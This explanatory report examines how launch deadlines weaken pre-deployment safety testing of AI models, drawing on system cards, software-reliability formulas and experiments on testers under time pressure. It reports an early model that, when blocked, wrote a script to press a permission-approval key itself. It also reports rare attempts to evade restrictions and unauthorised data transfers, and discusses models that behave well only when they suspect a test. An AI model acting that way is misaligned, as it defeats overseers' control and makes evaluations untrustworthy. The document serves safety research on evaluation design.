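# How release deadlines affect pre-deployment safety evaluations of AI models

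## What pre-deployment evaluations are and how a launch date can affect them

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a new AI model before its developer releases it to the public. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon; unwanted behaviour, such as a model misreporting its own work; and weak safeguards, meaning refusals and filters that a determined user can get around. The practice is recent. OpenAI dates its work with outside testers to the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. The British government's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) started building its own team in November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

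Developers often run these tests in the last weeks or days before a launch date they have already set. OpenAI employees told The Washington Post that staff had about a week to test GPT-4o in 2024. As a result, evaluators may find less than they would with more time, and the company may do less about what they find because changing its plans has become harder by then.

### One model from training to launch

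The AI company Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners in April 2026. The model is a convenient example because Anthropic described most of the stages in its system card, the report that a developer publishes on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Some companies call this report a model card.

During training, engineers save copies of the model called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them snapshots). They also keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because testers can learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses to discuss them. Anthropic tests several checkpoints and bases its final judgement on the release candidate, which is the version it intends to release, and on the trend across the checkpoints before it.

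A developer's own staff use a model well before the public does, which is called internal deployment. Anthropic had given staff access to earlier models as soon as the tests run during training looked acceptable. Mythos Preview improved so much in training that the company added a step. It kept the first usable version away from its internal coding agents for 24 hours while a team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick checks. For example, the team replayed a week of real coding requests and pressed the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, and staff got access on 24 February.

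The check missed the behaviours that later worried Anthropic most, which emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring. In hindsight, the company explained that its automated auditor had difficulty simulating very long working sessions, that a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of real use, and that the 24-hour limit encouraged everyone to focus on the most obvious failures.

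Many of the worst behaviours were also rare, so testers are more likely to see them if they have time to read more outputs. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. In one case, an early version that was blocked from starting a second agent with the permission checks off wrote a script that pressed the approval key for it. If a behaviour appears independently in one output out of 10,000, a tester who reads 5,000 outputs has about a 39% chance of seeing it at least once, and would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Unauthorised data transfers appeared in under 0.0002% of outputs, so a tester would need to read 1.5 million or more for a 95% chance of seeing one.

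Anthropic's own teams and outside groups, including government organisations, then ran fuller evaluations. The company found that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help, so it held back general release. Anthropic acknowledges that, near the end of the process, it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities.

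If training overruns and the launch date doesn't move, there is less time between the release candidate and the launch, and much of that time is for evaluation. (Anthropic chose the 24-hour limit itself, and for internal use, so that episode is evidence about short windows and only indirectly about launch dates.) Evaluators who start on an earlier checkpoint get more time, but they test a model that nobody will release. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, made its observations on an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, and Anthropic released the model on 9 November. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on such "proxy" models, but it says that how similar a proxy has to be is still an unsolved question.

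A model can also do harm before its public launch. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, warns that outsiders can steal the weights, employees can misuse the model, and a model with unintended goals can sabotage research from inside the company. Tests in the last week before launch come too late to prevent these harms. METR still considers pre-deployment testing probably necessary because of the harms that outside users could cause.

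### Who runs the tests, and how

The developer's own staff do most of the evaluation, as Anthropic states of its own models in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. External evaluators contribute too, including METR, Apollo Research (which studies models that covertly work against their developers), and government institutes such as UK AISI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture.

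External evaluators' access to models and information varies a good deal. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. METR could read the model's reasoning, and Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers the same, though the pilot programme looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Such access depends largely on the companies' goodwill. "You have to stay on their good side," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).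 Chan attributed short testing windows and limited access to that dependence.

UK AISI's list of subjects is fairly typical: help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, effects on society such as manipulation, the ability to act for long stretches without supervision, and the strength of the safeguards. Automatically graded questions and tasks take the fewest resources. Expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model by hand, takes more, as do uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who have only a tool such as a search engine.

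A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to draw it out. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, more computation, extra training or better tools. Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. If testers don't have time to build a decent scaffold, a hacking test can understate the model's skill.

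UK AISI sorts its tests into tiers by how long they take. Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Standard tests, which add manual elicitation and some expert probing, take another week or two, and the deepest tests take several weeks. Worrying results in one tier lead to tests in the next. This saves time, but UK AISI notes that the light tests are the least likely to show a model's full abilities, and that if they miss an ability, evaluators won't go on to run the deeper tests that would have caught it.

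### What a result can do

Evaluations help determine whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards should ship with it, according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). A result can clear the model for release, or it can lead the developer to add safeguards, restrict access, or stop the release, either for good or until a retrained version does better. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added a safeguard that routed risky requests in fields such as biology and hacking to an older, weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). With Mythos Preview, Anthropic restricted access. It later released a single model in two versions. Fable 5.1 went to everyone with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but relaxes some of those safeguards, went to vetted users.

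Most large developers have a safety framework, a written policy on which risks they test for and what they must do when a model reaches a given threshold. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. A framework is meant to settle the consequences of a test result in advance, but in practice the people deciding still have a good deal of discretion. For example, Anthropic notes in the card for Mythos Preview that its policy did not require it to withhold the model from general release.

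### Findings and force

An evaluation can protect people only if the evaluators notice a problem and the company acts on it. It therefore matters both what the evaluation finds, including how sure the evaluators can be that a problem is absent, and whether those findings have the force to delay, restrict or change a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that outside evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access and resources, or if their findings don't influence the decision.

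A deadline weakens findings mainly by producing false negatives, results that miss a problem or ability the model has. With one to three weeks of access, evaluators can often identify only the obvious vulnerabilities, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They rely on existing prompts and public benchmarks. They usually have no time to design new tests or build a scaffold suited to the model, and they cannot repeat a run that fails for a minor technical reason. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the developer may change the model so much in 20 business days that the evaluators' version no longer resembles the released one.

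A rushed evaluation can also produce a finding that is vague but not wrong. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a minimal set of tasks, including 38 of its hardest software problems, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model did too well for the tasks to set one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, relying on past trends and a little information from Anthropic. Someone who wants to launch can treat this judgment as clearance, though it would not satisfy anyone who requires proof of a limit.

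Evaluations also lose force near a launch date for other reasons. If evaluators find a serious flaw two months before launch, the developer can retrain the model and test it again, and few people outside will know. If they find the same flaw two days before, the company may have briefed journalists and promised customers access, and perhaps a rival is about to launch too. Setting a date also shifts the burden of proof from those who think the model is ready to those who think it is not. The likely outcome is a waiver, which is a decision to go ahead despite a known problem or an unmet requirement. A waiver can be sensible when the problem is small or easy to fix after launch, but close to the date a company may grant one it would have refused a month earlier.

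Launch records alone cannot show whether a deadline made evaluators less likely to detect a problem or made a detected problem less likely to change the launch. If a model has a serious problem, the launch changes with probability *d* × *f*, where *d* is the chance that evaluators detect the problem in time and *f* is the chance that a detected problem changes the launch. As an invented example, suppose that without a deadline *d* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.9, which gives 72%. If a rush cuts *d* to 0.5 at one company, the probability falls to 45%. If a rush instead cuts *f* to 0.55 at another, it falls to 44%. The two companies' launch records would look about the same, but more testing time would largely fix the first company's problem, while even perfect detection would raise the second company's figure only to 55%.

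Each effect needs its own kind of evidence. To learn how a deadline affects what evaluators find, a researcher can have two teams test the same model for different lengths of time, or keep testing after the launch and count what the first round missed. To learn how a deadline affects how much those findings influence the launch decision, the researcher has to ask whether the same warning would have led to a different decision if the launch had been further away. That takes records of what the decision-makers knew and when they knew it, which companies seldom publish. Counting waivers is a poor substitute for these records, since a company that tests for two days instead of two months may have none to count simply because it found fewer problems.

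Both inquiries also need data on rushed releases that turned out well. Suppose ten launches ended in harm, eight of them after hurried testing. The rush may explain a great deal if two in ten of all launches are hurried, but it explains nothing if eight in ten are. Calculating that share requires counting the uneventful launches, so each of them matters as much as a harmful one. However, a short run of uneventful launches is only weak evidence that hurried testing is safe. If hurried testing let through a harmful problem in one launch out of twenty, a company would still have a 77% chance of making five hurried launches in a row with nothing going wrong.

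## Formal models of testing against a fixed date

Software engineers have been trying to work out when to stop testing since at least the 1970s. A common starting point is a curve that predicts how many faults testers will have found by a given day. Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, proposed one that engineers still use:

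m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here m(t) is the number of faults testers can expect to find in t days, a is the number they would find if they never stopped, b is the rate at which they find any one fault, and e is about 2.718. The formula follows from the assumption that testers find faults at a rate proportional to the number still hidden, so progress is fast at first and then slows.

Suppose that a new AI model has 20 problems and that b is 0.05 a day, which gives testers roughly a 5% chance of finding each remaining problem on any given day. They would find about 4.4 of the 20 in 5 days, 12.6 in 20 days and 19 in 60 days. (These numbers, and those in the worked examples below, illustrate the logic. They are not estimates for any real AI model.)

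The curve also shows why a training overrun matters most for a short evaluation. If the overrun takes five days from the test, testers lose about 3.4 findings when ten days were planned, but only about 0.3 when 60 were planned.

### What a clean result is worth

Evaluators often report that they looked for a dangerous ability and didn't find it. How much that should reassure anyone depends on how likely they were to find it if it was there. Suppose there is a 20% chance, before any testing, that a model has a particular severe problem, and that testers would find it at the same rate of 0.05 a day. The chance that they miss it for t days is e^(−bt), so by Bayes' rule the probability that the problem exists after a clean test is

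0.2e^(−bt) / (0.2e^(−bt) + 0.8)

The probability of the problem is then about 16% after 5 days, 8% after 20 and 1% after 60. A company that made no mistakes could truthfully announce "no evidence of the problem" in all three cases, but after 5 days the probability has hardly fallen from its starting value.

After a short test, most of the confidence still comes from people's prior beliefs. Someone who started at 2% would be at 1.6% after five clean days, and would still differ by a factor of ten from someone who started at 20%. METR's judgment on Claude Mythos 5 relied on prior beliefs in much the same way.

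Aviation has a similar shortage of test time. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), flight tests before certification might provide about 1,000 flights, while an aircraft type may go on to make 100 million or more. The tests can't support confidence in all of those flights, but together with prior assurance that the software is free of faults, they can support confidence in the first six months of a small fleet's operation. Those six months then provide evidence for the next six. A developer can build up evidence in a similar way if it first releases a model to a few partners, but not if it releases the model to all its users at once.

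### When it pays to stop testing

More testing always finds more on this curve, so the curve alone gives no reason to stop. Okumoto and Goel added costs. As Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, set out their model, c1 is the cost of fixing a fault during testing, c2 is the higher cost of fixing it after release, and c3 is the cost of a day's testing, which can include the cost of delay. For a product with a long life, the total cost of releasing on day T is

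C(T) = c1·m(T) + c2·(a − m(T)) + c3·T

On day T, another day of testing finds about ab·e^(−bT) more problems. Each saves c2 − c1, and the day costs c3. The company should go on testing while the saving is larger than the cost, and stop when they are equal:

ab·e^(−bT)·(c2 − c1) = c3

Solving for T gives the optimal release time:

T* = (1/b) ln(ab(c2 − c1)/c3)

Suppose there are the same 20 problems and c2 − c1 is 10. If a day's delay costs 1, the company should test for about 46 days and release with 2 problems undiscovered. If a day's delay costs 5, it should test for about 14 days and release with 10 undiscovered. If a day's delay costs 10 or more, it shouldn't test at all. *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency* (Huang and Lyu, 2005) cites earlier work by Barry Boehm for the estimate that c2 is usually about ten times c1 for ordinary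 software.

Delay becomes more expensive once a launch date passes. *Optimal Release Policies of Software System with Scheduled Delivery Time* (1986) includes a penalty that grows with each day past the promised delivery date. Suppose that date is day 20 of testing, and each day of testing costs 1 before it and 5 after it. Until day 20, each further day of testing saves more than it costs. On day 20, another day would save about 3.7 but cost 5, so the company releases then, with about 7 problems undiscovered. Without the date, it would have continued testing until day 46.

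Even so, the company should be willing to move the date. If training overruns and leaves only 10 days for testing, another day of testing would save about 6.1 once the launch date arrives, and the company would do better to postpone the launch by about four days.

The same costs affect whether a company should delay release to fix a problem that testers have found. The formula treats repairs as instant, but suppose the problem would cost an extra 10 after release and takes three days to fix. If each day of delay costs 1, waiting costs 3, and the company should wait for the fix. If each day costs 5, waiting costs 15, and a company that minimizes its costs will grant itself a waiver and release without the fix, even though the finding is just as certain.

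This analysis assumes that one party bears every cost. When an accounting program crashes, its maker pays for the repair and loses customers, so c2 is largely the maker's own cost. When an AI model helps someone carry out an attack, the victims bear most of the harm, while the developer bears much of the cost of delay through lost sales and falling behind rivals. Suppose the full extra cost of a missed problem is still 10, but the developer bears only 2 of it. If delay costs 1 a day, the developer stops testing after 14 days instead of 46. If delay costs 5 a day, it doesn't test at all. In general, a developer that bears a share s of the extra cost stops testing (1/b) ln(1/s) days too early, or releases at once if it would have tested for fewer days than that when bearing the full cost.

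Delay can also harm outsiders, who go without a useful product for longer. But some of the developer's loss is business that goes to a competitor, which is a much smaller loss for society as a whole. So the developer may set c3 too high from the public's point of view, as well as setting c2 too low.

### Hidden shortcuts

In the formulas above, testers are equally thorough every day, whatever the schedule. Austin (2001), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, instead modelled people who care about quality but fear for their careers if they miss a date. They can take a shortcut their manager won't notice.

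INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) retells one of Austin's examples. A team that was late installing software in a new factory took a shortcut. It knew the shortcut would eventually crash the system, when the team's role would be less obvious. The team met its deadline, but the software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

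*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which two developers work for one manager. Each faces an unrealistic deadline with probability p, and neither knows about the other's deadline. A developer with an unrealistic deadline can admit the delay or take a shortcut. A developer who admits a delay while the other appears to be on time suffers a career penalty, C. Shortcuts damage the company's reputation, which penalizes each developer by Q1 if one of them takes a shortcut and by Q2 if both do. C is larger than Q2, and Q2 is larger than Q1.

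Suppose one developer expects the other to be honest. Admitting a delay then hurts only if the other has a realistic deadline, so it costs (1 − p)C on average. A shortcut costs Q1. Honesty is the better choice when

p ≥ 1 − Q1/C

With C = 4 and Q1 = 2, the threshold is 0.5. If one deadline in five is unrealistic, the developer loses 3.2 on average by admitting a delay and 2 by taking a shortcut, so the developer takes the shortcut. If nine in ten are unrealistic, the developer loses only 0.4 on average by admitting a delay, because the other developer is probably late too.

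Managers often add slack so that fewer deadlines are unrealistic, but unless the slack removes every unrealistic deadline, people may still take a shortcut each time they face one. Austin concluded that managers could instead set deadlines so aggressive that people routinely miss them and nobody is ashamed to say so. Managers should then plan around a separate, more generous estimate of the finishing date.

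A weakness of the argument is that above the threshold, shortcuts by both developers are as stable an outcome as honesty by both, because if one developer always hides delays, the other always looks bad for admitting them. Austin expected people to settle on the outcome that is better for both. In laboratory tests, Basten and colleagues found that students took fewer shortcuts when unrealistic deadlines were more common, but many still took them above the calculated threshold. Shape of Code's *A prisoner's dilemma when agreeing to a management schedule* (2019), a software engineering blog post, objects that the model has no practical use because nobody has reasonable estimates of the penalties or p.

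Austin's model still helps show what could go wrong in an AI evaluation. An evaluator who is short of time might leave a broken scaffold unrepaired, or report a low score as if it were the limit of the AI's ability, and an executive who reads only the summary couldn't tell. Austin's remedy is poorly suited to public launch dates, since a company can't routinely miss dates it has promised to customers. The company could instead set early internal targets that people are free to miss, and announce a launch date only after the tests. It could also reduce C directly by not penalising evaluators who ask for more time, or have a second team read the test logs, which would make shortcuts harder to hide.

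In Austin's setting, the two developers' deadlines are independent, whereas a late training run leaves every evaluation team with less time at once. This may make honesty easier, because a team that asks for more time is less likely to be the only one. However, all the teams may also keep quiet because each expects the others to.

### How well the assumptions fit AI models

The discovery curve depends on strong assumptions. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists the assumptions that each fault has a constant rate of discovery and that repairs are instant and perfect. Huang and Lyu add that repairs introduce no new faults. A programmer can sometimes correct one line of code without changing the rest, but retraining an AI model to remove one behaviour can change others. Clean results from the earlier version are then weaker evidence about the new one.

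Problems also differ in how hard they are to find. Suppose that ten of the 20 problems are easy, with a rate of 0.095 a day, and ten are hard, with a rate of 0.005. The average is still 0.05, but testers find far fewer problems in the long run than if every problem had that rate, as the table below shows. After five days the results are almost the same (4.0 findings with mixed rates and 4.4 with equal rates), so a team that stops then cannot tell whether it has a few weeks of work left or many months.

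Problems are not independent either. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), which applies these curves to outages of machine-learning services, gives two reasons why findings may follow an S-shape, slow at first and then faster. Testers may need time to analyse a failure before they can report it, or finding some faults may make others detectable. Both are plausible for AI models. A team may find nothing until its scaffold works, and finding a way around one refusal may expose all the problems it was hiding. The last column uses the version for delayed reporting, m(t) = a(1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt)), with the same a and b.

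| Days of testing | All problems equally hard | Half easy, half hard | S-shaped discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 12.6 | 9.5 | 5.3 |
| 60 | 19.0 | 12.6 | 16.0 |

With S-shaped discovery, a five-day test finds almost nothing, and the team could easily mistake a slow start for a safe model.

Calculating the optimal release time also requires a value for b, which nobody knows in advance. It varied even between two conventional programs in Huang and Lyu's data. Testers of a database application removed 328 faults in 19 weeks, out of 358 known after a long period of testing. Testers of a command-and-control system removed 136 in 21 weeks, out of 188 known after three and a half years. If the simple curve applied to both, b would be about 13% a week for the first program and 6% for the second.

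An error of that size greatly changes the recommended release time. In the earlier example, halving b to 0.025 moves it from day 46 to day 64 if delay costs 1 a day, and from day 14 to day 0 if delay costs 5 a day. When discovery is slow, each day of testing achieves less for the same cost, so the formula can make immediate release optimal just when testers are worst at finding problems.

Testers can avoid guessing b by using the results to decide when to stop. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session with an AI system will show a kind of failure that testers haven't seen. The method works like a gambler's bet that this chance is already below some limit, such as 10%. The gambler gains money after each session without a new kind of failure and loses money after each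 new kind. When the gambler has 20 times the original stake, testers can stop with 95% confidence that the chance is below the limit.

Li and colleagues tried this method on real sessions with coding agents and sorted the failures into 538 kinds. The chance of a new kind of failure started at about 15% and fell slowly to below 10%. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance was below 10%. The bound on this chance remains valid whenever testers check it, so a company that has to stop on its launch date could still publish the bound it had reached. But the method counts trivial and catastrophic failures equally. Li and colleagues also point out that no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm if a failure too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

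Other stopping rules are narrower and consider only how precisely a score has been measured. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) presents software, hosted in a British government code repository, that ends a test when the uncertainty around a score is small enough, for example when a 97% interval is less than five percentage points wide. This saves time on tests whose scores have already settled. It doesn't help if poor elicitation made the score too low, because measuring the score more precisely doesn't correct that error.

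Repeated tests can also be too similar. A thousand prompts written from one template may provide little more evidence than a few. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who suspects that test outcomes depend on one another. As clean results accumulate, it becomes more plausible that each test is repeating the last. If the assessor is sure that the software has at least some faults, further clean results can eventually lower confidence that failures are rare.

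The hardest assumption to defend is that an AI model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it behaves well whenever it suspects a test, b is zero for the behaviour it conceals, and extra days of testing don't help detect that behaviour. The severe problem in the earlier example had a prior probability of 20%. If such a problem has an even chance of staying hidden in every test, a clean 60-day test leaves a probability of about 12% that it exists, instead of 1%, and no length of testing can bring that below 11%.

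Evaluators can't easily measure how large that hidden share is. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared different measures of whether openly available models recognise tests and change their behaviour. Only one of 15 correlations between the measures was statistically significant, so a reassuring result on one is weak evidence about the others. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities needed to scheme against its developers. The tests recorded actions, such as whether the model changed a configuration file, so they could not distinguish a model that doesn't understand its situation from one that does and chooses not to act.

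Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, models the problem mathematically for evaluators who see only a model's outputs. Evaluators can miss an unsafe behaviour if few test inputs trigger it, even if the trigger is common in actual use. Extra days help only if evaluators use them to test enough new inputs. For models with such triggers, Srivastava recommends additional safeguards, including examining the model's internal workings and monitoring it after release.

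## Experiments on software testers under time pressure

Most formulas for when to stop testing treat testers as equally thorough whatever the schedule. Researchers have checked this by giving people the same software or written specification but different amounts of time. They usually measure effectiveness, which is the total number of defects a person finds, and efficiency, which is the number found per hour.

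A deadline can raise testers' efficiency (how many problems they find per hour) while lowering their effectiveness (how many they find in total). Testers find problems fastest at the start, so someone who stops early has a better hourly rate than someone who continues, even if the deadline doesn't change how either of them works. Effectiveness matters more for safety because users are exposed to the problems testers miss.

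*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila et al., 2019) reviewed 102 papers and found that time pressure tends to raise productivity and lower quality. The papers cover all kinds of software work, from programming to choosing which software to buy. There are few experiments on testing itself, and their results are less consistent.

### Paying people to hurry

In *Time Pressure* (2014), Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues had 54 students at a Finnish university review the requirements for a cash machine and, in a second session, for a web shop. The students had to write test cases and list defects in the requirements, such as a missing rule for what happens when the machine runs out of money. Most students worked once under time pressure and once without it.

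No student had a fixed time limit, but the scores of those under pressure were multiplied by a number that fell steadily from 1.8 after five minutes to 0.2 after 85. The table gives the average results. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A positive value here favours the students under pressure.

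| Measure | With pressure | Without pressure | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 4.32 | 4.77 | −0.19 |
| Test-case score | 23.61 | 23.50 | 0.02 |
| Defects found per hour | 5.90 | 4.33 | 0.65 |
| Test-case score per hour | 32.51 | 22.74 | 1.28 |

These averages imply that students took roughly 45 minutes under pressure and a little over an hour without it. They spent almost a third less time under pressure and wrote test cases that were just as good, which is evidence that deadlines don't always damage testing.

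The result for defects is less clear. Students under pressure found 9% fewer, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time (p = 0.342). Kuutila and colleagues overstate this result by listing it as a reduction in effectiveness. The 95% confidence interval for d runs from −0.59 to 0.20, which doesn't rule out a medium-sized loss or a small gain. The shortfall appeared only in the cash machine session, which always came first. Practice may have removed it by the web shop session, or the web shop may have suited hurried readers better.

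Students who spent longer found more defects (correlation 0.43). Mäntylä and colleagues therefore think that students under pressure found fewer defects only because they spent less time looking, and that pressure did not make anyone worse at finding them. If they are right, a calmer atmosphere won't help testers much unless they also get more time.

The kind of pressure probably matters too. A student who was close to finding a defect could keep testing for another five minutes by giving up a small part of a score worth at most 3.6% of the course grade, whereas a launch date is more like an ordinary time limit. Mäntylä and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on economic decisions by Kocher and Sutter, in which ordinary time pressure made decisions worse, but rewards that shrank with time made people faster without making them less accurate.

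### Many hurried testers or a few unhurried ones

Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012), in *More Testers*, studied a fixed time limit. They planted 24 defects in one part of jEdit, a text editor, alongside the real ones, and asked students to test that part. In one year, 79 students had two hours in a supervised classroom. The next year, 51 students tested the same features on their own for as long as they liked, and reported spending an average of 9.87 hours.

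The students with two hours found an average of 7.58 defects, and those without a limit found 11.28, a large difference (d = 0.95). But the students without a limit spent nearly five times as long to find about 50% more defects, so they found only 1.14 an hour, compared with 3.79 for the students with two hours.

Even without a time limit, the average student found only 21% of the roughly 54 known defects, and different students found different ones. Mäntylä and Itkonen therefore combined the reports of randomly chosen students to estimate what a group would find if its members worked independently. Five hurried students, who spent ten hours in total, found 71% more defects than one unhurried student who spent about ten hours alone.

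| Number of testers | Defects found with two hours each | Defects found with no limit | Shortfall from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.58 | 11.28 | 33% |
| 2 | 12.07 | 16.98 | 29% |
| 5 | 19.32 | 25.41 | 24% |
| 10 | 25.77 | 32.52 | 21% |

A manager with ten hours of work to assign should divide it among several people. If five people are already available, the manager will still learn more by giving them longer. But more people can make up for a short deadline, since two hurried testers found slightly more than one tester with no time limit.

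It isn't clear that pressure itself helped the groups succeed. Mäntylä and Itkonen suggest that people stop noticing defects after looking at a feature for hours, and that the students without a time limit probably went on too long because they didn't know when to stop. They also describe Biffl and Halling's study of requirements reviews, in which nobody had a deadline. One reader found 21% of the defects in six hours, while three readers working two hours each found 22.5%, so dividing the time made little difference there.

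The comparison has other weaknesses. The two groups came from different years, only one was supervised, and the second reported its own hours. Groups of testers also file many duplicate reports. If duplicates count as invalid, only 42% of the reports from five hurried testers were valid, compared with 73% for one unhurried tester. Someone has to sort those reports, and that person is also short of time just before a launch.

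Extra hours can also be wasted. Mäntylä and Itkonen cite an experiment in which reviewers found very few new defects after being told that more remained and given more time to look. Reviewers did better when they identified the causes of the defects they had already found and used them to search for others.

The closest evidence from professionals comes from accounting. Both papers cite an experiment by McDaniel in which 179 staff auditors checked an inventory with different amounts of time. Like the students testing jEdit, the auditors under time pressure were more efficient but less effective. Checking an inventory and testing software both involve searching for errors, so this is some reason to think the pattern isn't limited to students.

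### Testing that a system works

Time pressure could also change which tests people choose. Software testers tend to check that a program does what it should and neglect tests that might make it fail, which is a form of confirmation bias. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of earlier research, links this habit to more defects in released software.

Experiments outside software suggest that time pressure worsens confirmation bias. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a paper on pathologists who work with AI, describes two of them. Criminal investigators relied more on their existing beliefs when short of time, and a visible timer increased confirmation bias in legal judgments.

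Salman (2019), in *The effects of confirmation bias and time pressure in software testing*, looked for the same effect in 42 master's students, who wrote test cases for a music application that recommends artists and plans trips to their concerts. Half had 30 minutes, with repeated reminders of the time left, and the other half had 60 minutes. The task had taken about 45 minutes in a trial run.

The researchers sorted the tests into two kinds. If a specification mentions only that a telephone field accepts digits, a test that enters digits is consistent with it. A test that enters a plus sign is inconsistent, because it explores something the specification left open. The researchers identified 18 possible consistent tests and 50 inconsistent ones. They scored each student's bias as

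z = c/18 − i/50

where c and i are the numbers of consistent and inconsistent tests the student wrote. A score above zero means that the student covered more of what the specification described than of what it left out.

Every student scored above zero, although their teachers had encouraged them to think of inconsistent tests. Time pressure did not increase the bias. The hurried group's average score was slightly lower (d = −0.36), but not significantly so. The hurried students had half as much time but wrote only 12% fewer usable tests in total (174 versus 197).

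Using z may have hidden some of the harm from time pressure. Students in both groups wrote so few inconsistent tests that pressure could hardly reduce them further. Almost all the tests lost to the shorter deadline were consistent, and losing those lowers z, so a hurried student can appear less biased just by testing less. The experiment also had only 21 people in each group, which gave it less than an 80% chance of detecting an effect smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations.

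*Confirmation bias and time pressure* (Salman, Turhan and colleagues, 2023) reports three replications of the experiment and combines their results with the original. In the combined data, time pressure significantly increased confirmation bias. This is better evidence than the first experiment alone, but the results varied between sites for reasons the researchers could not determine, so the size of the effect may not be the same everywhere. Time pressure also emerged as a major cause of the bias in Salman's interviews with 12 practitioners.

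Testers may not notice when time pressure makes their work worse. In *Effect of time-pressure on perceived and actual performance in functional software testing* (2018), Salman and Turhan report two experiments with 87 graduate students. Time pressure significantly affected coverage, the percentage of the possible test cases that students correctly identified, but had no significant effect on how well the students thought they had done. Salman and Turhan call this overestimation, which implies that time pressure reduced coverage. If AI evaluators are like these students, asking them whether they had enough time is a poor way to find out.

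### From student testers to AI evaluators

The jEdit result probably applies best to red teaming, which also aims to find as many problems as possible. Red teamers, like software testers, differ in what they think to try. A developer that can't move its launch date could therefore have several teams test the model separately at the same time, if it has people to sort the overlapping reports.

Elicitation is a different sort of task because a team building a scaffold needs one thing that works, and half a scaffold may be useless. Mäntylä and colleagues make a similar distinction to explain an experiment by Topi and others, in which people had between 4 and 21 minutes to write database queries. Time pressure did not make them faster. If the same is true of elicitation, a team with half the time won't make up the difference by working harder.

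Confirmation bias could similarly lead AI testers to check that a model refuses the requests its safeguards were designed for and spend little time on requests nobody anticipated. But the students favoured confirming tests even when they had an hour, and six of the 21 in that group finished early, so a later launch date alone would not remove the bias. Managers could also reserve part of the evaluation for attempts to break the safeguards, or use automated tests for the expected cases, as Salman and colleagues suggest for ordinary software.

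AI evaluators are usually more experienced than these students, which may protect them from the effects of time pressure. In the requirements experiment, students with more work experience found more defects under pressure than without it (4.8 against 4.2), while those with less experience found fewer (4.1 against 5.1). This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.08). Mäntylä and colleagues also cite research in which time pressure harmed chess masters' moves less than weaker players'. However, evaluating a new AI model is far more complex than checking the requirements for a cash machine, and *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that pressure causes more errors in complex tasks than in simple ones.

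The sessions under time pressure were short, from 30 minutes for the music application to two hours for jEdit. Mäntylä and colleagues warn that their results don't show what happens when pressure lasts longer. An evaluation team may work under pressure for weeks and then start on the next model. Exhaustion could cancel the efficiency gains seen in a single short session.

In most of these experiments, the researchers also knew many of the defects in advance, so they could calculate what share the testers had missed. AI evaluators seldom know how many problems a model has. A developer could get a comparable figure by training flaws into a model and timing how long different teams take to find them. The developer would also need to weight the flaws by severity, which the student experiments did not do. Missing 9% of the defects is much more serious if one of them would help someone build a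 weapon than if they are all trivial.

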